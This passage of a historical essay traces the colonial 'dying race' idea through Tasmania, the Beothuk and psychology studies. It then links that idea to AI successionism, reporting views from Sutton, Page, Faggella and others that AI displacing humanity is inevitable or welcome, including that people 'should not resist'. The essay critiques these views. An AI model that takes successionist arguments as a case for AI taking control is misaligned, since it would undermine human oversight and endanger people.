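Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, worked backwards from the survivors. They could identify 311 palawa who were alive in January 1831, and they estimated what share of the original population this was. In their lowest model, venereal disease reduced births so much that by 1830 the population would have been 70 per cent of its original size. Sealers had first brought these infections in the late 1790s. Deaths from influenza and similar illnesses lower the figure to 43 per cent, and war and the loss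 of land lower it to 8.08 per cent:

311 ÷ 0.0808 = about 3,850 people

Their other two models add a severe form of scabies, which lets bacteria into the body through broken skin. In these models, 4.58 or 3.08 per cent of the population survives, which implies an initial population of about 6,800 or 10,100. Allowing for unrecorded survivors, the highest estimate is 12,106.

Dividing by such a small percentage magnifies any error. The lowest model, for example, deducts 27.2 per cent of the original population for respiratory disease, although only 70 per cent of that population was left to catch it. If we deduct 27.2 per cent of the remainder and change nothing else, about 16 per cent survive instead of 8, and the original population is about 1,900. The models alone therefore cannot exclude a low figure. In the 1970s the archaeologist Rhys Jones used a different method, multiplying the number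 of known bands by their likely size, and estimated 3,000 to 5,000.

#### The Black War

For generations the palawa had burned the bush to make open grassland, where kangaroos and wallabies came to feed. Settlers wanted this grassland for sheep, and after 1815 the government granted it to them in large blocks and supplied convicts to work it. Palawa fighters, who had at first attacked kangaroo hunters and their dogs, began attacking sheep and shepherds' huts. After 1827 they raided many more huts, often for flour, which suggests they were hungry.

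The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in November 1828, and armed parties hunted palawa bands. In October and November 1830 more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts marched across the settled districts in what colonists called the Black Line, and they captured two people.

Palawa fighters killed about 200 colonists in the war. The historian Richard Broome estimates that four palawa died by violence for each colonist killed, or about 800 people, and Ryan estimates 878. On these estimates, colonists killed about a fifth of the palawa if the starting population was 3,850, or about 7 per cent if it was 12,000.

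Disease was spreading at the same time. A respiratory illness, probably influenza, went through the colony in 1827 and killed so many settlers that a newspaper wrote of the bell "continually tolling". Long-term colonists suffered more than new arrivals, who had been exposed to such infections more recently, so long isolation had made some of the British vulnerable too. At a mission on Bruny Island, 22 palawa died between April 1829 and February 1830, more than half of those living there. One observer reported in 1829 that palawa camps that once had thirty or forty huts now had four or five.

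#### Flinders Island

George Augustus Robinson, who ran the Bruny Island mission, travelled Tasmania with palawa companions and persuaded most of the remaining bands to give themselves up. The government sent them to Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where they lived from 1833 at a settlement called Wybalenna. In 1846 eight residents petitioned Queen Victoria about their treatment. They said they had given up their country under an agreement with Robinson and Arthur, rather than surrendering as prisoners, and had kept their side of it.

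Between 1832 and 1841, 161 people died on Flinders Island, and only seven babies lived to their first birthday. The population fell by an average of 17.4 per cent a year. Most of the dead had pneumonia, influenza or tuberculosis, although the government was supplying food and medical care. Yearly losses were about 40 per cent in 1833, when many new people arrived, 3.5 per cent in 1836, and 37.5 per cent in 1837, when influenza broke out.

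Byard and Maxwell-Stewart calculate that women of childbearing age at Wybalenna averaged 0.028 births each per year, about a quarter of the 0.108 needed to keep the population stable. They suspect that gonorrhoea and chlamydia had left many women infertile, and that grief and exile made matters worse. In the years before the removal, sealers and stockmen had abducted many palawa women and girls. Colonists probably caused much of the infertility that Darwin compared with that of caged animals.

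#### Truganini and the survivors

Truganini was born on Bruny Island in about 1812. Colonists killed her mother, and sealers took her sister. She travelled with Robinson as a guide and interpreter, lived at Wybalenna, and in 1847 moved to Oyster Cove with the other survivors. In 1869 she learned that a surgeon had stolen the skull from the body of William Lanne, whom colonists called the last Tasmanian man, and that the surgeon's rivals at the Royal Society of Tasmania had removed his hands and feet. She begged that nobody do the same to her body.

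Truganini died in Hobart in May 1876. The Royal Society dug up her body two years later, and the Tasmanian Museum displayed her skeleton from 1904 to 1947. The Aboriginal community did not recover her remains until 1976, when they cremated her and scattered the ashes in the channel beside Bruny Island, close to where she had wanted to lie. In 2002 the Royal College of Surgeons in London returned samples of her skin and hair.

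In 1831 at least ten palawa women were living with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and the government apparently never moved them to Wybalenna. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from such women, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith or from women who had joined settler households. The families of the women who lived with sealers hunted muttonbirds on Cape Barren Island for part of their living, as their ancestors had. The state opened a reserve for them there in 1912, while officially maintaining that Tasmania had no Aboriginal people. Tasmania's parliament began returning land to the Aboriginal community in 1995, and Wybalenna was returned in 1999.

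#### The dispute over Windschuttle's book

In *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), the writer Keith Windschuttle accused Ryan, Henry Reynolds and other historians of inventing or exaggerating killings in Tasmania. He checked their footnotes against the archives and found that some did not support the historians' claims. He accepted only 118 killings of palawa as plausible. He put the original population at under 2,000 and blamed its collapse mainly on disease and on the way palawa men treated women. He described the attacks on settlers as robbery and murder rather than the defence of a country.

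The historians replied in *Whitewash* (2003), a collection edited by Robert Manne. Ryan admitted mistakes in her references but stood by her account, and her colleagues defended the evidence for a war over land. Finnane pointed out that Windschuttle's low population estimate makes the violence look worse. If colonists killed 118 people out of 2,000, they killed nearly 6 per cent of the population, while Australia lost a little over 1 per cent of its population in the First World War.

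Windschuttle found real errors, and historians cite sources more carefully because of him. But his figure of 118 counts only killings for which he found the records convincing, in a colony where killers had good reason to leave no record. He treated this minimum as close to the total. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart agree with him that disease was a major cause, but they reject his population figure and his attempt to separate disease from conquest. People who cannot reach their hunting grounds eat badly and die of infections "without a gun ever being fired".

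### The Beothuk

In Newfoundland, too, dispossession caused much of the decline. The Beothuk, who probably never numbered more than one or two thousand, depended on the coast for salmon, seals and seabirds in summer, and on caribou inland in winter. As English settlers spread along the bays in the eighteenth century, the Beothuk avoided them by moving inland, where there was too little food to last the year. Trappers and fishermen killed some, and tuberculosis killed others, including Shanawdithit in 1829. The governors forbade the killings from 1769, but the courts never punished anyone for them.

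Geneticists have looked for Beothuk descendants. In 2020 the biologist Steven Carr compared mitochondrial DNA from the skulls of Shanawdithit's aunt Demasduit and her husband Nonosabasut with that of living people, and found close matches, including one with a man in Tennessee. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to child, so a match shows that two people share an ancestor in the female line, but she may have lived long before the Beothuk became a separate people. The result is consistent with the Mi'kmaw tradition of having Beothuk ancestors, but doesn't prove it.

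### Deaths that governments could have prevented

Governments probably could not have prevented most deaths in the earliest epidemics. Before the end of the eighteenth century, doctors had no safe protection against smallpox and did not know what caused any infection. They knew about quarantine, but a few officers could not have isolated two continents indefinitely. Once ships were crossing the oceans regularly, terrible losses were likely whatever governments did. Good food and nursing would have reduced those losses, though nobody can now calculate by how much.

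This changed when Edward Jenner published his smallpox vaccine in 1798. In 1832 the US Congress paid for doctors to vaccinate Indians, but the secretary of war, Lewis Cass, told the doctors to go no further up the Missouri than the Mandans, and preferably to stop before reaching them. In 1837 smallpox killed about nine in ten of the Mandans. When the same epidemic moved north into Canada, Hudson's Bay Company traders vaccinated many of the Cree and their neighbours. The company needed them as trappers, an incentive the United States largely lacked with the Mandans. Far fewer people died where the traders vaccinated.

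There was no influenza vaccine in 1918, but isolation could stop the disease. That November a ship from Auckland brought it to Western Samoa, which New Zealand had occupied during the war. The administrator, Robert Logan, let the passengers land, and about 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. The governor of American Samoa, John Poyer, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. The two groups of Samoans shared a language, an ancestry and a climate, so this is a better-controlled comparison than any of Kunitz's.

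Arthur's government could have prevented some of the deaths in Tasmania, but probably not all of them. Influenza would probably have killed many palawa in the late 1820s even under a kind government, and doctors could not yet cure gonorrhoea. But the government could have punished the men who abducted women and kept sheep off some of the hunting grounds. It could also have stopped sending people to Wybalenna after the outbreak of 1833. Officials knew how fast the exiles there were dying because they recorded the deaths.

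## Surveys and experiments on beliefs about disappearance and inevitability

The records from Wybalenna do not show whether believing that extinction was inevitable made it easier for Arthur's officials to keep sending people there. But psychologists have tested related beliefs in people alive today.

### How many people think Native Americans have vanished

In August 2018, American news sites reported that, according to a survey, 40 per cent of people did not think Native Americans still existed. They cited *Research Findings* (2018) by Reclaiming Native Truth, a national campaign to change how other Americans see Native people. In *Do 40 Percent of People Think Native Americans Don't Exist?*, the writer Benjamin Radford says he searched the findings for this figure and could not find it. When he asked a reporter for her source, she named an activist, who did not reply to him.

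The figure may come from a different question. Fryberg, Dai and Eason, in *Omission as a modern form of bias against Native Peoples*, cite the same project as finding that more than 40 per cent of non-Native Americans agree that Native people are "people of the past". Someone could agree with that and mean only that an old way of life has ended. Small differences in wording can greatly change a survey's result. Radford recalls a 1992 poll whose confusing double negative made one American in five seem to doubt that the Holocaust happened. In a later poll, only 1 per cent said it might not have.

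The campaign's researchers also ran 28 focus groups, whose members largely believed that the Native population was shrinking, although census totals had been rising for most of a century. In a separate survey of 3,200 adults in September 2017, 62 per cent of those living away from reservations and nearby areas said they did not know any Native Americans. But 59 per cent of the whole sample agreed that the United States was guilty of genocide against Native Americans, and 63 per cent wanted the country to do more to help them.

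Stephanie Fryberg, a psychologist and a member of the Tulalip Tribes, suspects that direct questions miss some people who believe Native peoples have vanished, because they may be unwilling to admit the belief or unaware that they hold it. She and her colleagues used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair one idea with another. Of more than 38,000 non-Native Americans, 74 per cent associated the past more with Native Americans than with white Americans. The researchers conclude that these people believe Native peoples have vanished.

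The test's 74 per cent figure is good evidence of what Americans have been shown, but weaker evidence of what they would say is true. The same review cites a finding that 95 per cent of the first hundred Google images for "Native Americans" or "American Indians" were portraits from before 1900. Anyone who has mostly seen such pictures will quickly connect Native people with the past, even if they have a Native neighbour.

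In a 2020 survey of more than 6,000 Native people, 77 per cent felt that the average American thinks there are no "real" Native people left. Rhode Island's legislators used a similar idea of the "real" Indian when they declared the Narragansett extinct.

### Invisibility and support for rights

Fryberg and colleagues propose that people who rarely see or hear about living Native people come to think of them as belonging to the past. They suggest that this leads people to assume that Native people face little racism today, and to see no need for policies to help them.

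Three large surveys fit this account. One covered more than 4,500 students at twelve colleges, and over 91 per cent of them could not name a living famous Native person. The less participants knew or heard about Native people today, the more they favoured cancelling treaties, eliminating reservations and ending tribal self-government. But a survey that measures everything at once cannot show which came first, since a person who resents tribal rights may also avoid news about tribes.

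Another survey asked more than 4,000 non-Native participants about the high rates at which Native women and girls go missing or are murdered, and 65 per cent had not heard of the problem. Participants who thought of Native people as people of the past were more likely to blame the victims and less likely to support measures that might help. This is also only a correlation, but it is more relevant to the dying-race claim than attitudes to school lessons or sports mascots, because it concerns deaths that governments could act to prevent.

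For Reclaiming Native Truth, Fryberg's team also ran an experiment with 3,802 people. Participants read a text about Native history, current census figures, present-day disadvantages, the systemic oppression behind those disadvantages, or Native people's recent successes. The census figures and the successes made people less likely to think that few Native people were left. The texts about history, disadvantages and oppression made them more likely to think so.

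However, only the text about systemic oppression significantly increased support for tribal sovereignty, more resources and dropping Native mascots, even though it also strengthened the belief that few Native people remained. If that belief were the main obstacle to support, the text should have reduced support. Learning about the causes of Native disadvantage seems to have affected support more than beliefs about how many Native people there were.

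The later review describes what is probably the same experiment and puts more weight on visibility. It reports that the census and success texts weakened the idea of a people of the past more than the historical text did, and so led to more favourable attitudes. The two accounts are compatible if this indirect effect was small. The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not the belief, so something else in the texts may have changed people's attitudes.

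Support for banning Native mascots was 39 per cent among people who had not read the campaign's final messages and 53 per cent among those who had. Support for full tribal authority on tribal land was 63 per cent and 70 per cent, respectively. The messages combined history, shared values, present-day Native life and a call to action, so the test cannot show which part worked.

### Historical negation in New Zealand

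A person can know that an Indigenous people has survived and still think that nobody owes them anything. Psychologists in New Zealand study one such belief, historical negation, which is the view that past injustices against Māori have no bearing on the present. Like naturalisation, it implies that people living now bear no responsibility, but someone who holds it may accept that colonists caused a loss and say that it was too long ago to matter.

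In *Social representations of history and the legitimation of social inequality*, Sibley, Liu and colleagues (2008) measured the belief partly with statements from New Zealand political speeches, such as "We should not have to pay for the mistakes of our ancestors." Across three studies, people who agreed with such statements tended to oppose policies that would give resources to Māori.

In a later paper, *The Dark Duo of Post-Colonial Ideology*, Sibley distinguished historical negation from symbolic exclusion, which concerns whether Māori culture has a place in the national identity. In a sample of 447 New Zealanders, the two beliefs helped predict voting and policy preferences even after he controlled for personality, demographics and a general tendency to defend the existing system. Many white New Zealanders welcome Māori culture as part of the nation while denying that colonial injustices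 still matter.

The link between negation and opposition to redress is less informative than it sounds, because someone who agrees that "we should not have to pay" has almost answered the question about redress already. A person might also reject personal guilt for an ancestor's acts and still think the state should honour the treaty it signed in 1840.

In *Deprivation or Dominance?*, Lilly, Bertenshaw and colleagues (2026) followed 26,759 New Zealanders of European descent through up to seven yearly surveys to find out what leads people to this belief. They expected that people who came to feel their ethnic group was unfairly losing out financially would then become more dismissive of past injustice, but the estimated effect was zero to two decimal places.

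They did find an effect of social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. When a person's score rose one point above its usual level on a seven-point scale, their historical negation was on average 0.04 points above its usual level a year later. The effect in the other direction was 0.01. This suggests that people change their view of history to fit their view of hierarchy somewhat more than the reverse, which slightly supports historians who regard the dying-race claim as an excuse. But the effect is tiny, and none of the statements mentions extinction or inevitability.

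### Coming to like what seems certain

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Psychologists call this rationalisation, and some have proposed that it also makes people warm to an unwelcome event as it becomes more likely. If they are right, telling people that an extinction is certain could make them mind it less.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested the idea in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave 288 people in California a short survey that began with a forecast credited to experts. Depending on the version, the experts predicted a clear or narrow win for Al Gore, a tie, or a narrow or clear win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

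Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when they read that the candidate was likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. Their ratings of Bush also rose with his chances, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no reliable change.

In the second study, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a very large or very small change in their tuition fees. Students rated a large change more favourably the likelier it was, whether fees were going up or down. Likelihood made no difference to how they rated a small change. The forecasts shifted expectations only moderately. In a separate group of students, the average rating of the change's likelihood rose from 4.26 out of 9 in the 20 per cent version to 6.00 in the 80 per cent version.

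An election defeat or a higher bill seemed less bad when it was likely, but people's preferences did not reverse in either study. Students always preferred lower fees, and Republicans greatly preferred Bush.

Kay and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. William McGuire found in 1960 that people liked a statement better after he had persuaded them that it was probably true. In 1991 he and Claire McGuire found no rationalisation in a study of events such as a rise in ticket prices for sport. Tom Pyszczynski found in 1982 that people thought less of a lottery prize they were unlikely to win, but only if it was large. Kay's team inferred that people rationalise only what matters to them, and the tuition study supports that explanation. However, other theories predict the opposite, known as reactance, where people want something more as it becomes harder to get.

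Kristin Laurin (2018) extended the idea to real events in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. She studied people in San Francisco before and after a ban on plastic water bottles began, people in Ontario before and after a smoking ban, and Americans before and after Donald Trump became president. In each case people rationalised the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before. Laurin preregistered one of the studies, publicly recording her plan in advance.

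People already expected these changes, so likelihood alone cannot explain the shift that occurred when the changes took effect. Laurin's studies therefore add to the election and tuition experiments but do not repeat them, so they do not show how reliably the original effect recurs. They also suggest that a forecast of extinction "within a few centuries", like Lyell's, might change people's feelings less than news that a removal had already taken place.

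These findings are hard to apply to the nineteenth century because the participants were judging a president, a bill or a local rule that they would have to live with. A reader of *The Descent of Man* in London was judging the deaths of distant strangers, and may have had as little at stake as the Californians who supported neither party. A settler who wanted land had a great deal at stake, but he would have wanted it without a forecast. The findings apply best to people like Threlkeld, who cared about Aboriginal people and expected them to die out. If he reacted as the partisans did, extinction would have come to seem slightly less terrible to him, but there is now no way to check.

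### Testing the effect of calling a displacement "natural"

None of these studies directly tests whether people do less to stop a displacement when someone describes it as natural. The closest is an experiment that Fryberg and colleagues describe, in which some participants read about Native disadvantages with no explanation and others also read about the government policies behind them. Those who read about the policies were less likely to play down racism, which in turn made them less willing to end tribal sovereignty. So naming who was responsible seems to help. But the shorter text gave no cause, and people may react differently to no explanation than to being told the cause is natural.

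A direct test would give all participants the same account of a small people losing its land, with the same number of deaths and the same cost of helping. Half would read that such peoples naturally give way to larger societies, and half that named companies and officials had decided to clear the land. Because "natural" also suggests "unstoppable", the researchers would need to vary the chance of success separately, telling some people in each half that help had a 20 per cent chance of working and others 80 per cent.

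Participants could then choose how much of a cash bonus to give to a campaign against the displacement, since people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up. If the "natural" wording reduced donations even when help would probably work, loss of hope would not fully explain its effect. The researchers could also ask participants who was to blame, to see whether the wording had drawn attention away from the people responsible.

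With four equal groups, such a study would need about 800 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect of the wording of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the wording's effects in the hopeful and hopeless versions. It would also help to recruit some people who stood to gain from the displacement, as the colonists did, because a word that has no effect on a bystander might still be welcome to someone who wants the land.

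## Texts that link colonial extinction with replacement by machines

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper to warn that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on earth. The letter, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, was partly a joke. Some people now defend the prediction seriously, with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. AI succession means AI systems replacing humans as the beings that control or populate the future. Successionism is the view that this is desirable, or that people should not resist it.

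Several critics have compared successionism, or AI in general, with colonialism, eugenics or genocide, but nobody appears to have named the dying-race claim itself as a precedent. A few writers, beginning with H. G. Wells, have come close by discussing the destruction of a colonised people alongside the defeat of humanity.

### A letter from a settler colony

Butler left England for Canterbury, in the South Island, in 1859. He had refused to become a clergyman, and his family gave him the money to start a farm instead. *Samuel Butler's Influence* (During, 2016) explains that they approved of Canterbury because it was an Anglican project. The Canterbury Association had begun the settlement in 1850 on the principles of Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who wanted to keep colonial land expensive so that poor immigrants would have to work for richer ones. Wakefield wrote of settling "unoccupied land",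 but *Being Cut Off from All One's Kind* (Matthews, 2012) points out that his ideas, like all colonial ambition, meant acquiring land without regard to the claims of the people living there. Butler took up a sheep run near the headwaters of the Rangitata River and later went home with a profit.

Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in the Press on 13 June 1863. It proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, which had begun with the lever and was developing much faster than plants or animals. Butler argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He compared the useless parts that some machines kept from earlier models to the rudimentary organs of animals, and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

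Butler then asked what sort of creature would succeed humans "in the supremacy of the earth". He answered that people were building their own successors, machines with a growing power of self-regulation that would serve them as intellect serves us. He wrote, "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". The machines would still need people to feed, repair and build them, so humans would survive as something like horses or dogs, and would probably be better off. Butler called the outcome "simply a question of time". He ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and said that readers who thought this impossible were already slaves.

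British troops invaded Waikato, in the North Island, on 12 July, about four weeks after Butler's letter appeared. Settlers were used to hearing other people called an "inferior race", and Butler applied the same vocabulary to the settlers themselves. Te Ara quotes a writer who called the Māori "the loser" in the "struggle for existence", and Arthur Atkinson described shooting Māori as a "scientific duty" that same year.

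Nothing in the letter shows that he meant it as a comment on colonisation. He did not mention Māori, and the fighting was hundreds of miles away. Few Māori lived in Canterbury, most of which the Crown had bought from the Ngāi Tahu people in 1848. He also predicted subjection rather than extinction. Readings of the letter as a parable of empire rely on where and when it appeared.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as The Press recalled in its 1935 article *Darwin Among the Machines*. Matthews suggests that the novel, usually read as a satire on Victorian Britain, also retells Butler's arrival in New Zealand. But her subject is how the voyage and the colony affected a colonist's sense of identity.

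Colonised peoples do appear in an article that Butler sent from England in 1865, but there he rejected his letter's prediction that machines would displace people. He now argued that it was a mistake to treat machines as living things and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He described them as extra limbs, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. By this measure an Englishman with an umbrella, a watch and a pocket-book was better equipped than an "Australian savage" with a rug and a javelin, and Butler thought that life in tribes with few tools was "scarcely human". This was close to stage theory, but it ranked peoples by their tools instead of their food. He added, however, that the greatest physical differences now lay between rich and poor, since only the rich could travel to England whenever they liked.

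### The Martians and the Tasmanians

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells openly compares the Martian invasion to colonial extermination. Early in the novel, the narrator explains that Mars is cooling and that its inhabitants can escape destruction only by invading a warmer planet. He asks readers not to judge them too harshly, because humans had wiped out the bison, the dodo and what he calls their own "inferior races". The Tasmanians, he says, "were entirely swept out of existence in a war of extermination" that European immigrants waged over fifty years. He asks whether people with this record are such "apostles of mercy" that they can complain if the Martians fight in the same spirit.

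Wells later said that the effect of colonisation on the Tasmanians had inspired the plot of *The War of the Worlds*. Barnard had told his colleagues that inferior races must "give place" to higher ones. Eight years later, Wells's narrator described what had happened in Tasmania as a war waged by European immigrants.

The narrator still has much in common with Barnard. He ranks the Tasmanians as inferior and grants them a "human likeness" rather than calling them human. He treats their extinction as complete, although Fanny Cochrane Smith was alive in Tasmania when the book came out. He also excuses the Martians by appealing to nature, describing life as an incessant struggle for existence and saying that they have no other way out.

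The passage makes British readers imagine being the people whom others have decided to clear away. It is not a forecast about machines, since the Martians are living creatures who fight from inside them. They lose because the earth's bacteria kill them in a virgin-soil epidemic, which this time strikes the invaders.

### People who expect AI to succeed humanity

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the most famous person whom writers associate with successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 he accused the entrepreneur Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The philosopher Émile Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) gives a fuller but second-hand version of Page's view, in the words of the physicist Max Tegmark, who was summarising an argument he had heard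 Page make. In Tegmark's summary, digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and if people let digital minds be free, the result is almost certain to be good.

Richard Sutton has explained his reasons himself. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. His argument has four steps:

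1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The conclusion depends mostly on the last one, though, and Sutton had already included the word "inevitable" in it. He gave no examples of intelligence reliably bringing power. The first step describes how politics works now, which is a reason to expect that nobody will stop AI development but does not show that nobody could.

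Sutton accepted that succession might turn out well or badly. He encouraged people to feel positive about it, and described designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He said it was "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel replied that kinship was not enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

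He has also said, more starkly, that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession, as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. These statements are hard to reconcile with a voluntary change unless everyone who would be displaced agrees to it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claimed more than Sutton about inevitability but less about succession. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In their view, physical limits and economic incentives have more or less settled which technologies people will develop and in what order. They compared humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

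Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery separately. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two rival inventors filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Isolated civilisations also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, both peoples had intensive farming, cities on a grid, tax officials and professional armies. The authors concede that human cloning looks like a technology people have refused, but argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect AI that does a worker's whole job to be profitable much sooner, so they think companies will build it whatever anyone prefers. They think people should welcome this, because automation could bring abundance and much longer lives.

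Barnett and colleagues do not predict that humans will die out. They also leave out the conquest, in which the Spaniards and their Indigenous allies destroyed the Aztec capital within two years of Cortés's arrival. The conquest was not relevant to their point, which was how alike the two societies had become before they met. Still, they use one of the most famous encounters in colonial history only as evidence that technology follows a fixed course.

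Luke Drago, co-founder of a technology company, answered the Mechanize essay three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). He argued that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. With his title, he likened the essay to the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. William Apess attacked a colonial use of much the same doctrine in his 1836 Boston speech.

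Other successionists openly accept human extinction. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future. At one in New York in September 2025, he described consciousness as a flame and suggested that humanity might not be the best torch to carry it. A researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that he did not mind if humans failed to survive, because AI had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. The author David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

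Nobody has measured how common the view is. Vox says it is not fringe, and Torres thinks it is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, but both rely largely on interviews and on gatherings of people who already hold it. Faggella told a guest who disagreed that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would be against him.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020), a short conference paper, draws the fullest link between colonial extermination and the fear of AI. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, traces the idea that more intelligent people should rule back to Aristotle, who held that those who lack reason are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, he writes, Europeans justified power by piety or birth. From the seventeenth century they needed to justify conquest, and Aristotle's argument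 let them claim that peoples they considered mentally inferior were unfit to govern themselves or their lands. Europeans conquered with better technology, then treated that technology as proof that they were more intelligent.

Cave gives Tasmania as an example of where this could lead. He cites the historian Michael Adas on Frederic Farrar, a Victorian clergyman who thought that the backwardness of "primitive peoples" explained and justified even the extermination of the Tasmanians. Farrar said they had not "added one iota" to the world's knowledge, arts or morals.

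Cave argues that people who have grown up with this way of thinking will understandably expect more intelligent machines to enslave them. He notes that Wells made the same connection using aliens. Cave also uses this argument to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that affluent white men talk most loudly about the dangers of superintelligence. Such men have long defended their position by claiming superior intelligence, so if a machine were more intelligent, they would have to give up either their position or that defence of it.

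Cave connects colonial extinction with replacement by machines through intelligence rather than inevitability. Farrar was excusing an extermination that he believed had already happened, while the dying-race claim was a forecast. Cave also explains why people fear superintelligence but says little about why some would welcome being replaced. However, the fourth step of Sutton's argument depends on the same link between intelligence and power.

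His explanation is plausible, but he has not tested it. He says he is assuming that this history still shapes beliefs, and he supports the assumption with studies in which people associated intelligence with particular races or with men. None of those studies included questions about AI. The fear could also be justified even if he is right about where it comes from.

### Inevitability and genocide

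In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit examines why people might adopt successionism whether or not it is true. Kulveit starts with the discomfort of people who build AI, most of whom know the arguments that it could end in disaster and also want to think of themselves as good. Other people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. An ideology that makes replacement look heroic, deserved or unavoidable would relieve all of them.

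Kulveit's list of materials for such an ideology includes contempt for humanity, the idea that AIs are our children, and what he calls "narratives of inevitability". These make obsolescence "seem like destiny rather than defeat". His impression is that many large-scale ideologies contain such a narrative and that basically all genocidal ones do. He names communism, fascism and many religious fundamentalisms.

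Kulveit does not include colonialism in his list and describes no historical case. Governor Burnett's message to California's legislature would have given him better evidence than a general impression. He says these narratives are also common in ideologies that have killed nobody, so finding one in successionism does not show that successionism is dangerous. His example is a sentence from Barnett and colleagues, who were writing about jobs.

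In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett examines how such narratives work in two 2024 essays by the heads of leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can do. Barkett argues that AGI is the result of decisions by particular companies and investors, but that both men present it as the next stage of history. He calls this "teleological naturalization". Teleology is the belief that a process is directed toward a goal.

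Altman put an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and summed up decades of competing research and heavy spending in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett observes that the phrase leaves out everyone who made it work. In 1849 J. A. Roebuck wrote that the other type of man "disappears" when Europeans arrive, and the grammar of his sentence leaves out the people responsible in the same way. Barkett does not discuss colonial writing of this kind, and takes his concepts mainly from studies of how governments and companies picture technological futures.

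The case against Amodei is weaker. Barkett quotes him as saying that democracy and the rule of law are where humanity "was already headed" and that AI could get it there sooner. But Amodei qualified this in the same passage with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and he was talking about political values, not the arrival of AGI. Both men promised that people would live better, and neither was asking readers to accept the end of humanity. Barkett also notes that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

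### Eugenics and the meaning of "extinction"

Torres compares successionism with eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, while those Torres calls "digital eugenicists" want digital beings to replace biological humans altogether, either by copying human minds into computers or by building AIs that don't need us. One of Torres's examples is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued that if the earth's resources could support artificial creatures with better lives than ours, people should "engineer our extinction" to make room for them. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes digital succession as both a eugenic fantasy and a false claim about what is "cosmically inevitable".

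Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction mean only final extinction, because they count digital successors as part of "humanity".

Colonial writers changed the meaning of "extinct" in the opposite direction from successionists, who can define humanity so broadly that it survives after every human being is dead. Barnard and the Rhode Island committee defined a people so narrowly that they could call it extinct, or nearly so, while its families were still growing up around them. Torres does not draw this parallel or discuss colonial extinctions in the essay. Karl Pearson, who championed both eugenics and colonial conquest, would have been a link between the two subjects.

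Torres's category is too wide. It includes Altman because he signed up to have his brain preserved for copying into a computer, though that reflects a hope for his own survival. It also includes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. Yudkowsky was describing a hypothetical choice, and he is one of the most determined opponents of building superintelligence.

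### AI as a new coloniser

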